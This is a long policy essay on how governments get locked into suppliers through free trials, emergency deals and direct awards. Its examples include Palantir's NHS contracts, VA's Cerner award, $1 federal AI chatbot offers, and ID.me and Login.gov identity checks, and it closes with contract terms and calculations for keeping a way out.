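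Even a well-informed company may have trouble proving that an agency misjudged the market. In February 2026 GAO rejected protests by G2 Ops against cloud orders worth $76 million and $65 million that Amazon and Microsoft had received without competition. G2 Ops had not shown that the agency's market research was flawed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026). An agency that publishes its draft and the reasons for each criterion gives companies a chance to object while mistakes are still easy to correct. If the agency ignores their objections, a judge can examine the published reasons, which are better evidence than an official's later recollection.

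## Free trials, emergency deals and direct awards

Fair tender requirements come too late if an agency already depends on one product. A supplier can offer its software on a free trial, or sell it quickly in an emergency, and the software may be running part of a service before the agency drafts a tender.

Suppose a benefits office tries a free AI assistant for six months. Caseworkers learn how to phrase their requests and build 200 letter templates in it. Technicians connect it to the case files and rename the data fields to suit it. When the office holds a competition, it requires a system that can use the existing templates and start within four weeks, from a company that knows benefits data. Each requirement is reasonable alone, but only the company that ran the trial can meet them all.

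Part of that company's advantage is real, because its product has worked in that office and switching costs money. But the office never tried a rival's product, so it doesn't know how one would have performed.

### Palantir's £1 contract

The US data company Palantir was courting the National Health Service (NHS) in England before the pandemic. In July 2019 its UK head, Louis Mosley, hosted a dinner for guests including David Prior, the chair of NHS England, which oversees the service. Afterward Prior invited Mosley to suggest how Palantir could help "structure and curate our data", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021). In January 2020 Prior and five NHS experts watched a demonstration of Foundry, Palantir's data software, in San Francisco. The emails the Bureau reported contained no promise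 of a contract, and NHS leaders were also discussing data with Microsoft and Amazon. But NHS leaders already knew Palantir's software when the emergency began two months later.

| Date | Deal | Price | Open tender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Trial for the Covid-19 data store | £1 | No |
| Mid-2020 | Six-month extension | £250,000 a month | No |
| December 2020 | Two-year contract | £23.5 million | No |
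| January 2023 | Six-month extension | About £11.5 million | No |
| June 2023 | Move to the next platform | About £25 million | No |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform | Up to £330 million over seven years | Yes |

Palantir therefore had more than £60 million of NHS work before it won an open competition. The two-year contract cost about £980,000 a month, nearly four times the rate of the 2020 extension. The increase does not prove overcharging, because the work may also have grown. But the NHS could tell almost nothing from the £1 price about what it would eventually pay.

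The first deal is easy to defend because officials needed a national picture of the pandemic within days, and a tender would have taken months. The two-year deal is harder to defend because the emergency was by then nine months old. Replacing the software during a winter wave would have been reckless, but NHS England could have renewed the deal briefly while it ran a competition. Instead it used G-Cloud, a government catalog of cloud services that does not require buyers to publish a tender, according to Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020). The contract also allowed the NHS to later use the tool for "general business-as-usual monitoring".

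The news site openDemocracy, supported by the campaigning law group Foxglove, went to court arguing that NHS England had not done the required assessment of the risks to patients' data (Dyer, 2021, *Government faces legal action over £23m deal involving patient data*). The case ended in March 2021 without a ruling, so no judge decided whether the NHS should have held a competition. The campaigners said the government had promised not to extend the contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public (Digital Health, 2021, *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’*). An NHS spokesperson replied that openDemocracy had dropped a "completely spurious claim" that it could not win (City AM, *NHS hits back in legal row over £23m data deal with Palantir*).

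By 2022 Palantir had also hired Indra Joshi, who had led the health service's work on AI, and Harjeet Dhaliwal, a deputy director of data services at NHS England. This gave the company two people who knew how its customer approached data, shortly before it bid for a much larger contract. The hires do not show that either person favored Palantir while in office.

### The Federated Data Platform

The Federated Data Platform connects data that hospitals keep in separate systems. Staff can use it to match a patient waiting for surgery with an available operating theater, for example. Each participating hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) has its own version, and NHS England runs a national one.

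NHS England says it chose Palantir fairly. According to its *Contract explainer*, any eligible supplier could bid, and many assessors scored the bids against published rules and criteria. The winning consortium also included Accenture, PwC, the consultancy Carnall Farrar and an NHS support body. The contract initially commits the NHS to only three years, with options to extend. Palantir may not sell NHS data or use it to train an AI model. The NHS owns the common data format and the tools it commissions, while Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry, the underlying product.

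Critics think the earlier deals had already decided the competition. At a Health and Social Care Committee hearing in June 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the Labour MP Ben Coleman said that Palantir "lowballed", gave free advice and then locked its customers in. He gave no figures. Palantir's three years of NHS experience must have helped it write a good bid, but that alone would not make the tender unfair. The marks each bidder received for experience and for the cost of moving off the Covid-19 system would be better evidence. If Palantir would have won without those marks, the £1 trial did not decide the competition.

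The decision to buy a single complete product may have mattered as much as the scoring. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, told the hearing that officials had looked for British companies with the necessary capability and found none. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer of the NHS in Greater Manchester, said his region's own system could do anything Palantir's could for the regional board that plans care, and also held data from family doctors and social care. He described the national platform as an all-in-one product and thought British suppliers could easily provide the same parts between them. Most such companies cannot bid alone when a contract requires one complete product. Rob Thompson, the health service's chief digital officer, replied that most hospitals had nothing as good as the platform. Both men may be right, since Greater Manchester built its system for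 planning, not for running wards.

### Uptake and benefits

By June 2026, 139 of England's roughly 200 trusts were using the platform and 170 had signed up, or about 70 and 85 percent. Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026) records a minister's forecast that 85 percent of trusts would adopt it by March. The government's claim to have met its target holds only if signing up counts as adoption.

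Thompson told MPs that these numbers showed that hospitals wanted the platform. But they are weaker evidence of demand than Thompson suggested, because the national contract pays for up to 240 local bodies to use the platform, which makes it something like a free trial for a hospital. Hennessy warned that local bodies did not know what it would eventually cost them. Under NHS planning guidance, every trust was also expected to join and start using the core products by 2028/29, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). After trusts asked about this, officials clarified that it was not an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them.

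Hospitals that had relied on spreadsheets seem to have gained most. Hennessy's professional network surveyed its members and found that the least digitized organizations were benefiting. Hennessy also told MPs that these organizations, which had no system of their own to return to, were most at risk of lock-in.

The benefits are uncertain because the NHS has no good comparison. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform. Hennessy noted that software can shorten a waiting list by removing people who have died or already had treatment, but the remaining patients may wait just as long. Foxglove reported that a third of trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before. That comparison has the same weakness, since strikes, staff shortages or building work could have reduced the number.

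According to its *Evaluation*, NHS England agreed to make its claims about benefits better reflect the underlying data after the government's statistics regulator asked it to. NHS England had commissioned Imperial College London to evaluate the platform, but only in February 2026, almost two years after the contract began. The final report is due in 2029.

### The 2026 decision

The first three years of Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform end in March 2027. The "break clause" politicians referred to was the government's option not to extend the contract (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). NHS England said it had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it was leaving. Its last tender had taken more than 15 months, so by the time MPs questioned officials in June 2026, another full competition of that length could not have finished before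 March.

Two committees of MPs have asked the government to end its NHS contract with Palantir. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for an in-house replacement or a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that the health committee followed in July, citing public mistrust and "contested benefits". Palantir's Mosley said that what some "ideologically motivated campaigners" wanted would harm patients, according to Salisbury CND's *MP rejects Palantir's claims that criticism of NHS England deal*. Gill told MPs that other parts of government had recently ended contracts with Palantir, including one for housing Ukrainian refugees. Those exits show that leaving is possible, but a housing program is much easier to move than software in 139 trusts.

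MPs also raised personal ties. Coleman, citing the Financial Times, said that the health department's most senior civil servant had been an adviser to Carnall Farrar at the time of the tender. Gill said she understood that none of the people named in the newspaper had taken part in awarding the contract. That answers the concern about the 2023 award, but Coleman was asking who should step aside from deciding whether to extend the contract.

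On November 16, 2026, the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised a new tender built around open standards. He did not say whether Palantir could bid.

A government review had reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical. Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, objected that nobody needed to replace it that quickly, because the contract obliges Palantir to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after it ends. If ministers had let the contract expire in March 2027, that support could have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract ends, so Palantir could have been running the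 platform for those two years in either case.

The difference is how firmly the government has committed to leaving. The contract still has two further one-year options, which could take it to March 2031. Thompson told MPs that preparing to leave would mean halting development on the current platform while a new one caught up. Hospitals that had only just joined would have lost two years of improvements.

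The new timetable is tight. Frith expects the tender to start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. It would then finish between January 2029, about two months before the contract ends, and June 2029, three months after. Thompson had estimated that buying a replacement and moving to it would take one to three years, so ministers may need Palantir's help beyond March 2029 even if everything goes to plan. Imperial's final report, also due in 2029, could again arrive too late to inform the choice.

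Campaigners disagree about what they have won. Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026), while Hegarty (2026) said in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the extension looked "disturbingly like" lock-in. Hegarty also reported that Palantir's chief lobbyist had told MPs the company would use the two years to position itself for future contracts. Any incumbent would do that. The public evidence for dependence on Palantir is strong, but it does not establish that officials rigged the 2023 tender.

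### Veterans Affairs and Cerner

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) chose a supplier without competition so that its system would match another department's. In June 2017 its secretary, David Shulkin, announced that VA would replace VistA, the medical records system it had built, with software from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The Pentagon had chosen Cerner's software in a competition two years earlier. Shulkin argued that one shared system would let service members' records follow them into veterans' care. He also said VA could not wait the roughly 26 months that the Pentagon's purchase had taken.

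US law lets the head of an agency skip competition when doing so is in the public interest, after notifying Congress, and Shulkin used that exception. CliniComp, a smaller records company, sued, but the courts held that it had no standing because it had not shown that it could handle a contract of that size. As in Oracle's case over the Pentagon's cloud contract, no company with a realistic chance of winning the work challenged the decision in court.

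Three private citizens were also involved. ProPublica reported in 2018 that Marvel Entertainment chairman Ike Perlmutter, doctor Bruce Moskowitz and lawyer Marc Sherman influenced VA policy through their connection to President Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. They reviewed a confidential draft of the Cerner contract. They said they had only offered help as volunteers. Their involvement was improper in this kind of purchase because rival companies and the public could not see it. But Moskowitz criticized Cerner's software, and VA did not sign until May 2018, so the reporting does not suggest that the three got Cerner the contract.

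The contract was worth $10 billion over ten years, and VA put the full cost of the project at about $16 billion. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated $49.8 billion over 28 years, including years of maintenance. Its estimate for installation alone, which is more comparable to VA's, was $32.7 billion over 13 years, about double VA's figure. A competition would not necessarily have produced a better estimate, but rival bids would have given VA something to compare its own estimate with.

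Buying the same product was not enough to make the two departments' systems compatible. In 2022, their inspectors general found that the departments had not consistently moved patients' older records into the new system or connected all their medical devices to it. At the first hospital, in Spokane, the software sent thousands of doctors' orders to a queue that staff did not know about. VA's inspector general linked the fault to harm to 149 patients.

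VA stopped most of the rollout in 2023, after five sites, and renegotiated the contract so that it could decide each year whether to continue. The rollout reached a sixth site, which VA shares with the Pentagon, in 2024. In 2025 VA scheduled 13 more sites for 2026, starting in Michigan, and aimed to complete the rollout at its roughly 170 medical centers as early as 2031.

Shulkin had a serious reason for choosing Cerner, and an official with no tie to the company could well have made the same choice. VA's larger mistake was committing to a national rollout before it knew whether the software worked in one of its own hospitals. It could have made a direct award for Spokane and a few other sites, and let the results determine whether to continue with the rest.

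### AI models for a dollar or less

In August 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA) brought nearly free AI trials to the whole federal government. OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1, including to Congress and the courts. Google followed at 47 cents per agency through 2026, and in September xAI offered Grok at 42 cents for 18 months.

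Whether an agency must seek competing offers generally depends on the price. US agencies could then buy almost anything costing up to $10,000 without seeking other offers, a limit that has since risen to $15,000. A $1 license for 50,000 employees is far below that, but it can shape how a department works for years. Security reviews still apply, but they check whether a product is safe to use and don't compare how well other products would do the job.

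The offers had merit because they let agencies learn what the models were useful for before spending serious money, and agencies had a choice of suppliers. For $2.47, a department could try ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same tasks. GSA also set up a shared service, USAi, where agencies could test models from several companies. A department that spent the year comparing models this way would end it as a better-informed buyer than one that gave every employee the first product on offer and mostly learned to use that product.

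Not all the offers lasted as planned. In February 2026, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Offices that had built their work around Claude had to change tools for a reason unrelated to price or quality. The first year of OpenAI's offer was due to end in August 2026, while xAI's offer lasts until March 2027.

The announcements set no price for the period after the trial. If a supplier then charges $20 per user per month, 50,000 licenses will cost $12 million a year. An agency should negotiate that price before the trial begins, when it can still easily turn the product down. At renewal, it should count how many employees used the product. If only 15,000 of them used it every week, licenses for that group would cost $3.6 million a year.

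### When a direct award is defensible

A direct award, a contract given to one company without competition, can be the right choice in four situations.

| Situation | What the agency should be able to show | Limit on the award |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency | Waiting for bids would cause serious harm | Only the time needed to run a competition |
| Only one capable supplier | A public notice drew no credible alternative | The part of the work that only this company can do |
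| Compatibility with an existing system | The two systems have exchanged real data in a test | A few sites until the test succeeds at scale |
| A small experiment | The price and the number of users are low | No right to follow-on work |

An emergency justifies awarding a contract quickly, but later extensions need their own reasons. US law generally limits contracts awarded for urgency to a year unless the head of the agency approves a longer term. The best time to start planning a competition is the day after signing the emergency contract. If NHS England had done so in the spring of 2020, a 15-month process would have ended in mid-2021. Instead, the first open competition Palantir faced ended in November 2023.

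Claims that only one company can do the work need an outside check, because the officials making them often know one product much better than the others. Britain's Procurement Act generally requires a public notice before a direct award, which gives rivals a chance to object. The notice should describe the problem rather than name a product, because few companies will answer a notice asking who else can supply Foundry, but several might say they can connect hospital records.

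Someone should also check the price, since there are no rival bids to compare it with. The agency can ask what other customers pay, or have an independent engineer estimate the cost. A very low price deserves the same attention as a high one, because the supplier presumably expects to earn the money back later.

### Rules for a trial

An agency can get most of the benefit of a trial without letting the trial determine what it buys. Before staff start using the product, the agency should put five safeguards in place, in this order.

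1. **Set a time limit.** The trial ends on a fixed date unless a named official signs a reason for continuing. Three months is often enough for an office tool. The limit fails if the service cannot run without the product by then, so staff should keep the old process working until the trial is over.
2. **Write down a success measure.** A hospital might require that patients wait three weeks less for surgery than patients at similar hospitals without the software. The number of logins, or the length of a list that the software itself cleans, would not be enough. The agency should record the starting figures too, because it can rarely reconstruct them later.
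3. **Include a second supplier.** Both products get the same data, tasks and training time. If no other company will take part, the agency can compare the product with ordinary software or with an improved version of its current process. Splitting users at random between the two keeps enthusiasts from all choosing the same one.
4. **Agree an exit plan.** It says who owns the templates and connections that staff build, in what format the supplier will return the data, and when it will delete its copies. The agency should try exporting some data halfway through, while the supplier still hopes for a sale.
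5. **Do not count trial experience in the later scoring.** Bidders can show that they have done similar work elsewhere, but they get no points for having worked with this agency.

The ban on counting experience is the hardest of these to enforce. Evaluators who have used a product for a year will find it easier to understand than its rivals, whatever the scoring weights. The trial supplier will also know which data is messy and which managers are unhappy. The agency should give every bidder the trial results, a description of the data and a chance to work with a sample of it. It should also include evaluators who did not take part in the trial.

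Many suppliers offer free products to gain an advantage in a later sale, so they may be less willing to offer them on these terms. An agency can pay a modest fee instead. If it pays two companies $40,000 each for a three-month test before a $12 million purchase, the test costs less than 1 percent of the contract. For a tool that ten people will use for a month, a one-page agreement with an end date, a measure of success and a promise to delete the data is enough.

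## Keeping a way out of digital identity contracts

Governments find it especially hard to leave a supplier that checks citizens' identities. A government that does so may have to ask millions of people to prove who they are again, and some will lose access to benefits or tax records in the meantime. The supplier also has unusual power over the public. A company that matches faces to passport photos decides in practice who can use a service, because the people its software rejects may never get to speak to the agency.

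### How an online identity check works

| Step | What happens | Who usually controls it | Who may get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | A person opens an account and gives a name, address and identity number | The supplier, under rules the agency accepts | People without a phone or email address |
| Document check | Software judges whether a photographed license or passport is genuine | The supplier | People with a worn card or a poor camera |
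| Face match | Software compares a selfie with the photo on the document | The supplier, or a company that licenses it the software | People who look different from an old photo |
| Fallback | A human checks the people the software could not verify | The supplier, the agency or another company | People who cannot wait hours for a video call |

Face-matching software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and accepts those above a threshold. Suppose a million people apply for a benefit and 20,000 of them are impostors. At one threshold, the software stops 90 percent of the impostors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the genuine applicants, or 49,000 people. A stricter threshold stops 95 percent of the impostors but wrongly rejects 10 percent of the genuine applicants, so it catches 1,000 more impostors and turns away another 49,000 genuine applicants. Choosing between these thresholds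 is a policy decision, and an agency that accepts the supplier's default leaves that decision to the supplier.

### ID.me and the pandemic

ID.me, a Virginia company, began by confirming military service so that stores could offer discounts, and still does. It became a gatekeeper to public benefits during the pandemic, when more than 22 million Americans lost their jobs and criminals filed unemployment claims in stolen names. At least 25 state agencies hired ID.me and paid it nearly $45 million, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), which reports an investigation by the Democratic chairs of two House committees.

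ID.me's software could not verify 10 to 15 percent of users, so the company sent them to video calls with its staff. In April 2021 the average wait was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states where it checked unemployment claims, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. ID.me had stopped letting people book appointments because they were "hindering efficiency". The average wait was six minutes in New Jersey, which had also hired another company to check people in person. That probably explains much of the difference, though a smaller backlog could have helped too.

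In June 2021 ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, said that America had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, or as much as half of all the money paid. The investigators repeatedly asked ID.me how it had arrived at this figure, but it did not give them a method. The official estimates it offered as support were much lower and came out after Hall's statement. ID.me also cited a Heritage Foundation estimate of $357 billion, but Heritage had relied on ID.me's own number.

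The investigators compared Hall's figure with the $45.7 billion in potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general had identified. The inspector general's figure was probably far too low. A House subcommittee later put fraudulent payments at more than $191 billion, according to Route Fifty's *States were not prepared to face COVID-era UI fraud, congressional report says* (2024). ID.me was right that fraud was enormous, but its estimate was still about twice the subcommittee's figure. A company spokesperson said it was premature to call the estimate baseless and pointed to officials in five states who credited ID.me with helping to prevent billions in fraud, according to The Independent's *IRS contractor gets more scrutiny in congressional report*.

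ID.me was already working in 21 states two months before Hall made his claim, so the claim cannot have won it that work. It could have helped with later sales, because a larger fraud problem justifies a stricter and more expensive check. An agency deciding how much protection to buy should get its estimate of losses from an auditor that has no product to sell.

### The tax agency's contract

ID.me also gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a flattering account of its waiting times. At a meeting in April 2021, it told officials that the wait for a video call was "about 2 hours as of today", although the average that month was at least twice as long in most of the states it served. The figure may have been true for that day, but the IRS was considering a national service and needed to see the whole record.

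The IRS began ordering ID.me's service that June, through a Treasury agreement with a software reseller. It was in a hurry to launch an online portal that Congress had required for child tax credit payments. The portal needed level 2 of the three identity assurance levels set by the standards institute NIST. At that level, remote checks include a biometric comparison such as a selfie. Treasury officials told GAO that ID.me was then the only vendor certified at level 2 (*Taxpayer Identity Verification*, 2025). An official with no tie to the company would probably also have chosen it.

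The IRS became more dependent on ID.me afterward. It stopped admitting new users to its own older system that month and shut the system down in 2023. The IRS had good reason to replace it, since only about 40 percent of people got through, compared with about 70 percent for ID.me. But ID.me was now the only way into the agency's most sensitive online services.

In late 2021 the IRS announced that taxpayers would soon need an ID.me account to see their records online, and most would have to take a selfie to get one. Members of Congress from both parties objected. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, had said that the company compared a selfie only with the photo on the same person's ID. In January 2022 he admitted that it also searched a database of other people's faces to catch repeat fraudsters. The next month the IRS said it would move away from using an outside company for face recognition.

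The IRS eventually stopped requiring a selfie but kept ID.me as its vendor. Taxpayers could choose a video call with an ID.me agent instead. The IRS also ordered ID.me to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours and prove it had done so. GAO reports that between June 2021 and April 2025 the IRS committed $234.7 million to ID.me licenses and support.

During those years the IRS did little to find out whether another supplier would do better. It could not show GAO that it had set measurable goals of its own, and it relied on ID.me's assessments of its own performance. One of the company's measures, the "true pass rate", leaves out people who give up and people who are probably fraudsters. Suppose 1,000 people start, of whom 600 pass, 100 fail, 250 give up and 50 look fraudulent. The true pass rate is 600 out of 700, or 86 percent, but only 63 percent of the 950 apparently honest people passed.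 A rival could have the same true pass rate but be much better for the public because fewer people gave up.

### Login.gov's false claims

The obvious alternative to ID.me was Login.gov, the public sign-on service that GSA launched in 2017. Login.gov has no shareholders who profit from locking customers in, but it charges the agencies that use it, so its managers also had a reason to oversell it.

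GSA told agencies that Login.gov met NIST's level 2 standard, but Login.gov had never compared users with their identity documents, either by software or in person. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* found in 2023 that GSA had known about the shortfall. GSA had billed agencies more than $10 million for services that included the supposed level 2 checks. It had a legitimate reason to hesitate over face matching, which can make more errors for some racial groups, but it could have told its customers that.

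Public ownership made the deception easier to investigate. GSA's own lawyers reported possible misconduct to the inspector general, and a GSA official later told Congress that none of the employees identified as having misled customers still worked there, according to Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics*. But public ownership had not stopped managers from misleading customers. Login.gov's customers, like ID.me's, needed independent proof that the product met the standard.

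The failure also protected ID.me from competition. The IRS had ruled out Login.gov in January 2020 because it lacked level 2 checks, and GSA did not announce that Login.gov was certified until October 2024. Nine agencies also told GAO about technical problems, and eight about uncertain costs.

Even a public system can depend on a private supplier. Biometric Update reported that in 2024 GSA chose eight companies that could provide identity checks for Login.gov, under ten-year agreements worth up to $194.5 million in total. Jamison (2026), in *Xcelerate, Socure Land $163M Login.gov NG BPA Call Order*, describes a single five-year order for $163 million. Unless GSA has raised the original limit, that order accounts for 84 percent of it. GSA has other approved suppliers, but it will not know how quickly they could take over until it sends them some real identity checks.

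### Two systems in 2026

At the end of December 2025, Treasury made a direct award to ID.me that lets agencies place orders until December 2030 (Collins, 2026). The limit is about $1.03 billion, but an order for 2026 is worth at most $77.1 million (HigherGov, 2026), so actual spending may stay well below the limit.

The case for skipping competition was weaker than in 2021, because Login.gov had by then held its certification for more than a year. BidPulsar's *ID.me Sole Source Justification* describes the need as a secure, scalable system that meets federal rules, plus help preventing fraud, and nothing in that description is unique to ID.me. The award is also easy to miss because the contract database HigherGov lists it as "full and open" competition. GSA, which owns Login.gov, announced its own sole-source agreement with ID.me in July 2026, according to GovContractFinder's *Sole Source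 Justification for ID.me BPA* (2026). GSA buys for the whole government, so the agreement does not mean that Login.gov itself uses ID.me.

On August 31, 2026, the White House ordered agencies to offer Login.gov on public websites where individuals sign in. The memo, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), also directs agencies to use Login.gov for identity checks unless it does not meet a service's needs. Agencies may keep another provider for people Login.gov serves poorly, or to avoid burdening a large group who rely on an existing login, but they must phase out all others. The services that OMB considers most important to the public have one year to comply and others have two, according to *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026).

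The exception for existing logins is sensible, since pensioners could otherwise be locked out of their accounts. But it also gives governments a reason to keep a supplier simply because it has many users. ID.me reported more than 172 million members in July 2026.

Eight weeks after the memo, Treasury began requiring ID.me on TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem electronic savings bonds. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* that Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked for a delay, partly because many bondholders are older and may struggle with the change. Treasury replied that ID.me protects users from identity theft. The senators also complained that the IRS was still telling taxpayers they needed ID.me for most accounts. The IRS said taxpayers could use either ID.me or Login.gov. Trying each IRS service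 with a Login.gov account would show which ones accept it.

Kuttner (2026), in *Identity Crisis*, argues that government should not make people go through a for-profit company at all. To get his father's Second World War service record, Kuttner, a journalist, had to give ID.me a Social Security number, identity document and selfie. Such records become public 62 years after a person leaves the military, so it is hard to see what the check protected. Kuttner also calls ID.me a monopoly. That is fair for a website such as TreasuryDirect, which accepts only one login, but wrong for the government as a whole, since Login.gov has more than 180 million users.

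Moving every service to Login.gov alone would create a different dependence. Treasury's inspector general for tax administration raised security concerns about Login.gov in 2024, and ID.me says it has consistently outperformed the alternatives on fraud and customer service. The safest arrangement is for each important service to accept both, so people can still log in if one fails and officials can compare the two.

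### Aadhaar's three matching suppliers

India tried another way to avoid depending on one company, hiring three suppliers to do the same work for its Aadhaar identity system. Aadhaar gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face, and covers more than a billion people. To stop anyone from enrolling twice, software compares each new applicant with everyone already in the database. In 2010 the government authority in charge hired Accenture, L-1 Identity Solutions, and the Indian company Mahindra Satyam working with the French company Morpho to do this.

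The authority paid for each completed check and could send more of them to the supplier that performed best. A supplier that raised its price or became less accurate risked losing work within weeks. The authority could also send the same cases to two suppliers and look into any disagreement. The drawback is that each supplier needs its own copy of a searchable record of everybody to check each new person against.

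Splitting the work gave less protection than it seemed to, because Morpho's owner, Safran, bought L-1 in 2011 and so owned the technology of two of the three suppliers. A government that splits its matching among suppliers should require them to get its consent before a merger, or reserve the right to bring in a replacement.

Critics of Aadhaar also charge that technology executives shaped the whole system to suit their industry. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, led the authority that runs Aadhaar from 2009 to 2014, and volunteers from technology companies helped design the system. The authority's first head of technology later ran a company that built services on Aadhaar. Parliament passed a law governing the system only in 2016, after most adults had enrolled. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and taxes but struck down a provision that let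 private companies demand it, though a 2019 law let people choose to use it with private companies.

The critics are persuasive about how the decision was made, since Aadhaar went years without a statute that Parliament could debate and amend. It is harder to show that industry ties determined the outcome. A coalition government started Aadhaar and its rivals expanded it after winning power in 2014, so it had political support well beyond its designers. Supporters also had a public purpose, to stop middlemen from stealing subsidized food and cash.

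Competition among three suppliers did not help people whom the finished system turned away. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomized experiment in Jharkhand, where some ration shops began requiring an Aadhaar fingerprint check. On its own, the check did not reduce theft. The 23 percent of households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 percent less food. Those households needed another way to prove who they were, however well the matching software worked.

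### Open standards and MOSIP

A government can also reduce its dependence on a vendor by requiring open standards, which are published formats and rules that any company can use. OpenID Connect, for example, is a standard for confirming to one system that a person has signed in through another. If every agency website uses it, the government can connect a new login provider without rebuilding each site. International standards also exist for storing fingerprint images and the points that software extracts from them.

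Face data is harder to move between suppliers. Matching software turns a photo into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Each company does this in its own way, so one supplier's templates are usually useless to another. A new supplier needs the original photos or new ones.

Open-source software goes further than open standards because a government can run and change the program itself. The Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) began in 2018 at a university in Bangalore, with foundation funding, and drew on India's experience with Aadhaar. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used it for their national identity systems. It handles enrollment, stores the records and confirms people's identities on request. It does not include the biometric matching engine, which each country usually buys from a company and connects through a published interface.

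With MOSIP, replacing the biometric matching company therefore need not mean replacing the whole identity system. But a country may come to depend on the contractor that installs and adapts the software, especially if nobody in government understands the changes. Free code has limited value to a ministry that cannot hire engineers to run it, so part of the money saved on licenses should go to engineers' salaries.

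### What a supplier can charge when leaving is expensive

Suppose an agency needs identity checks for four more years. A rival supplier would charge $8 million a year, and switching would cost $9 million, so moving to the rival would cost $41 million in total. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $10.25 million a year before leaving becomes cheaper.

If the switch costs only $3 million, the total for leaving is $35 million and the ceiling falls to $8.75 million a year. The general rule is:

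ceiling = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years remaining)

The lower ceiling could save the agency up to $6 million over four years, so it can afford to pay something at the outset for terms that make leaving cheaper. It should pay less than $6 million, because a supplier with a fixed price or a reputation to protect may never charge the ceiling. Waiting weakens the agency's position, because if one year is left and switching would cost $9 million, the supplier could charge $17 million for that year.

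This calculation leaves out the public's time. If 5 million people each spend 20 minutes proving their identity again, they lose nearly 1.7 million hours. At $20 an hour, that is about $33 million, more than three times what the agency would spend on switching. Officials may stay with an overpriced supplier to spare the public the trouble, and the supplier can count on that when it negotiates.

### The terms that make leaving cheaper

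The agency should ask what makes up the $9 million and write a contract term for each part. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Part of the switching cost | Without the term | With the term | Contract term | Fall in yearly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving accounts and histories | $2 million | $0.5 million | Data export in an open format | $375,000 |
| Verifying people again | $4 million | $1 million | Ownership of templates, logs and proof of past checks | $750,000 |
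| Running two systems during the change | $2 million | $1 million | A tested handover | $250,000 |
| Helping people the new system rejects | $1 million | $0.5 million | A separate route run by the agency | $125,000 |
| Total | $9 million | $3 million | | $1.5 million |

The data export has to include the link between each login and the right tax or benefit record. Login suppliers generally identify a user to the agency by a code. If the agency stores only that code, it won't be able to match a new supplier's logins to its existing records. The agency should assign each person an agency identifier from the start, and its engineers should test the export every year by loading a sample into another system.

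Owning the face templates is of limited use to an agency, because a rival supplier usually cannot read them. Keeping the original photos would solve that problem but create a target for thieves. The IRS requires ID.me to delete biometric data quickly, which protects taxpayers but leaves little for a successor to inherit. A better compromise for most agencies is to keep a record of each identity check that includes the date, the assurance level and the kind of document, but no photo or template. A new supplier can accept that record for routine tasks and ask for a fresh check only when someone does something a thief would want to do, such as changing a bank account.

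The agency should also own the logs of every identity check, including failures and suspected fraud. It needs them to investigate a theft after the supplier has left, and to tell bidders how many people the system rejects. The contract should give investigators access to any fraud signals that the supplier considers a trade secret, even if rivals cannot see them.

To prepare for a handover, the agency could send 5 percent of new users, chosen at random, to a second supplier for one month each year. This would reveal broken connections in time to fix them and give the agency a fair comparison of the share of people each supplier verifies. The old supplier should also have to keep the service running at the existing price for a set period after the contract ends, much as Palantir must support the NHS platform for up to 24 months.

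The separate route is useful day to day, even if the agency never leaves its supplier. The IRS pays only for people whom ID.me verifies, which discourages careless rejections. But a person who needs a long video call costs the supplier more than one who passes in two minutes, and may bring in no more money. The agency should therefore pay for difficult cases separately or handle them itself.

The agency also has to staff the manual route for the busiest month. If 200,000 people apply and the software fails to verify 12 percent of them, 24,000 people will need help. At 15 minutes each, that is 6,000 hours of work, or 48 staff who each spend 125 hours a month with applicants. With 40 staff, 4,000 people would still be waiting at the end of the month.

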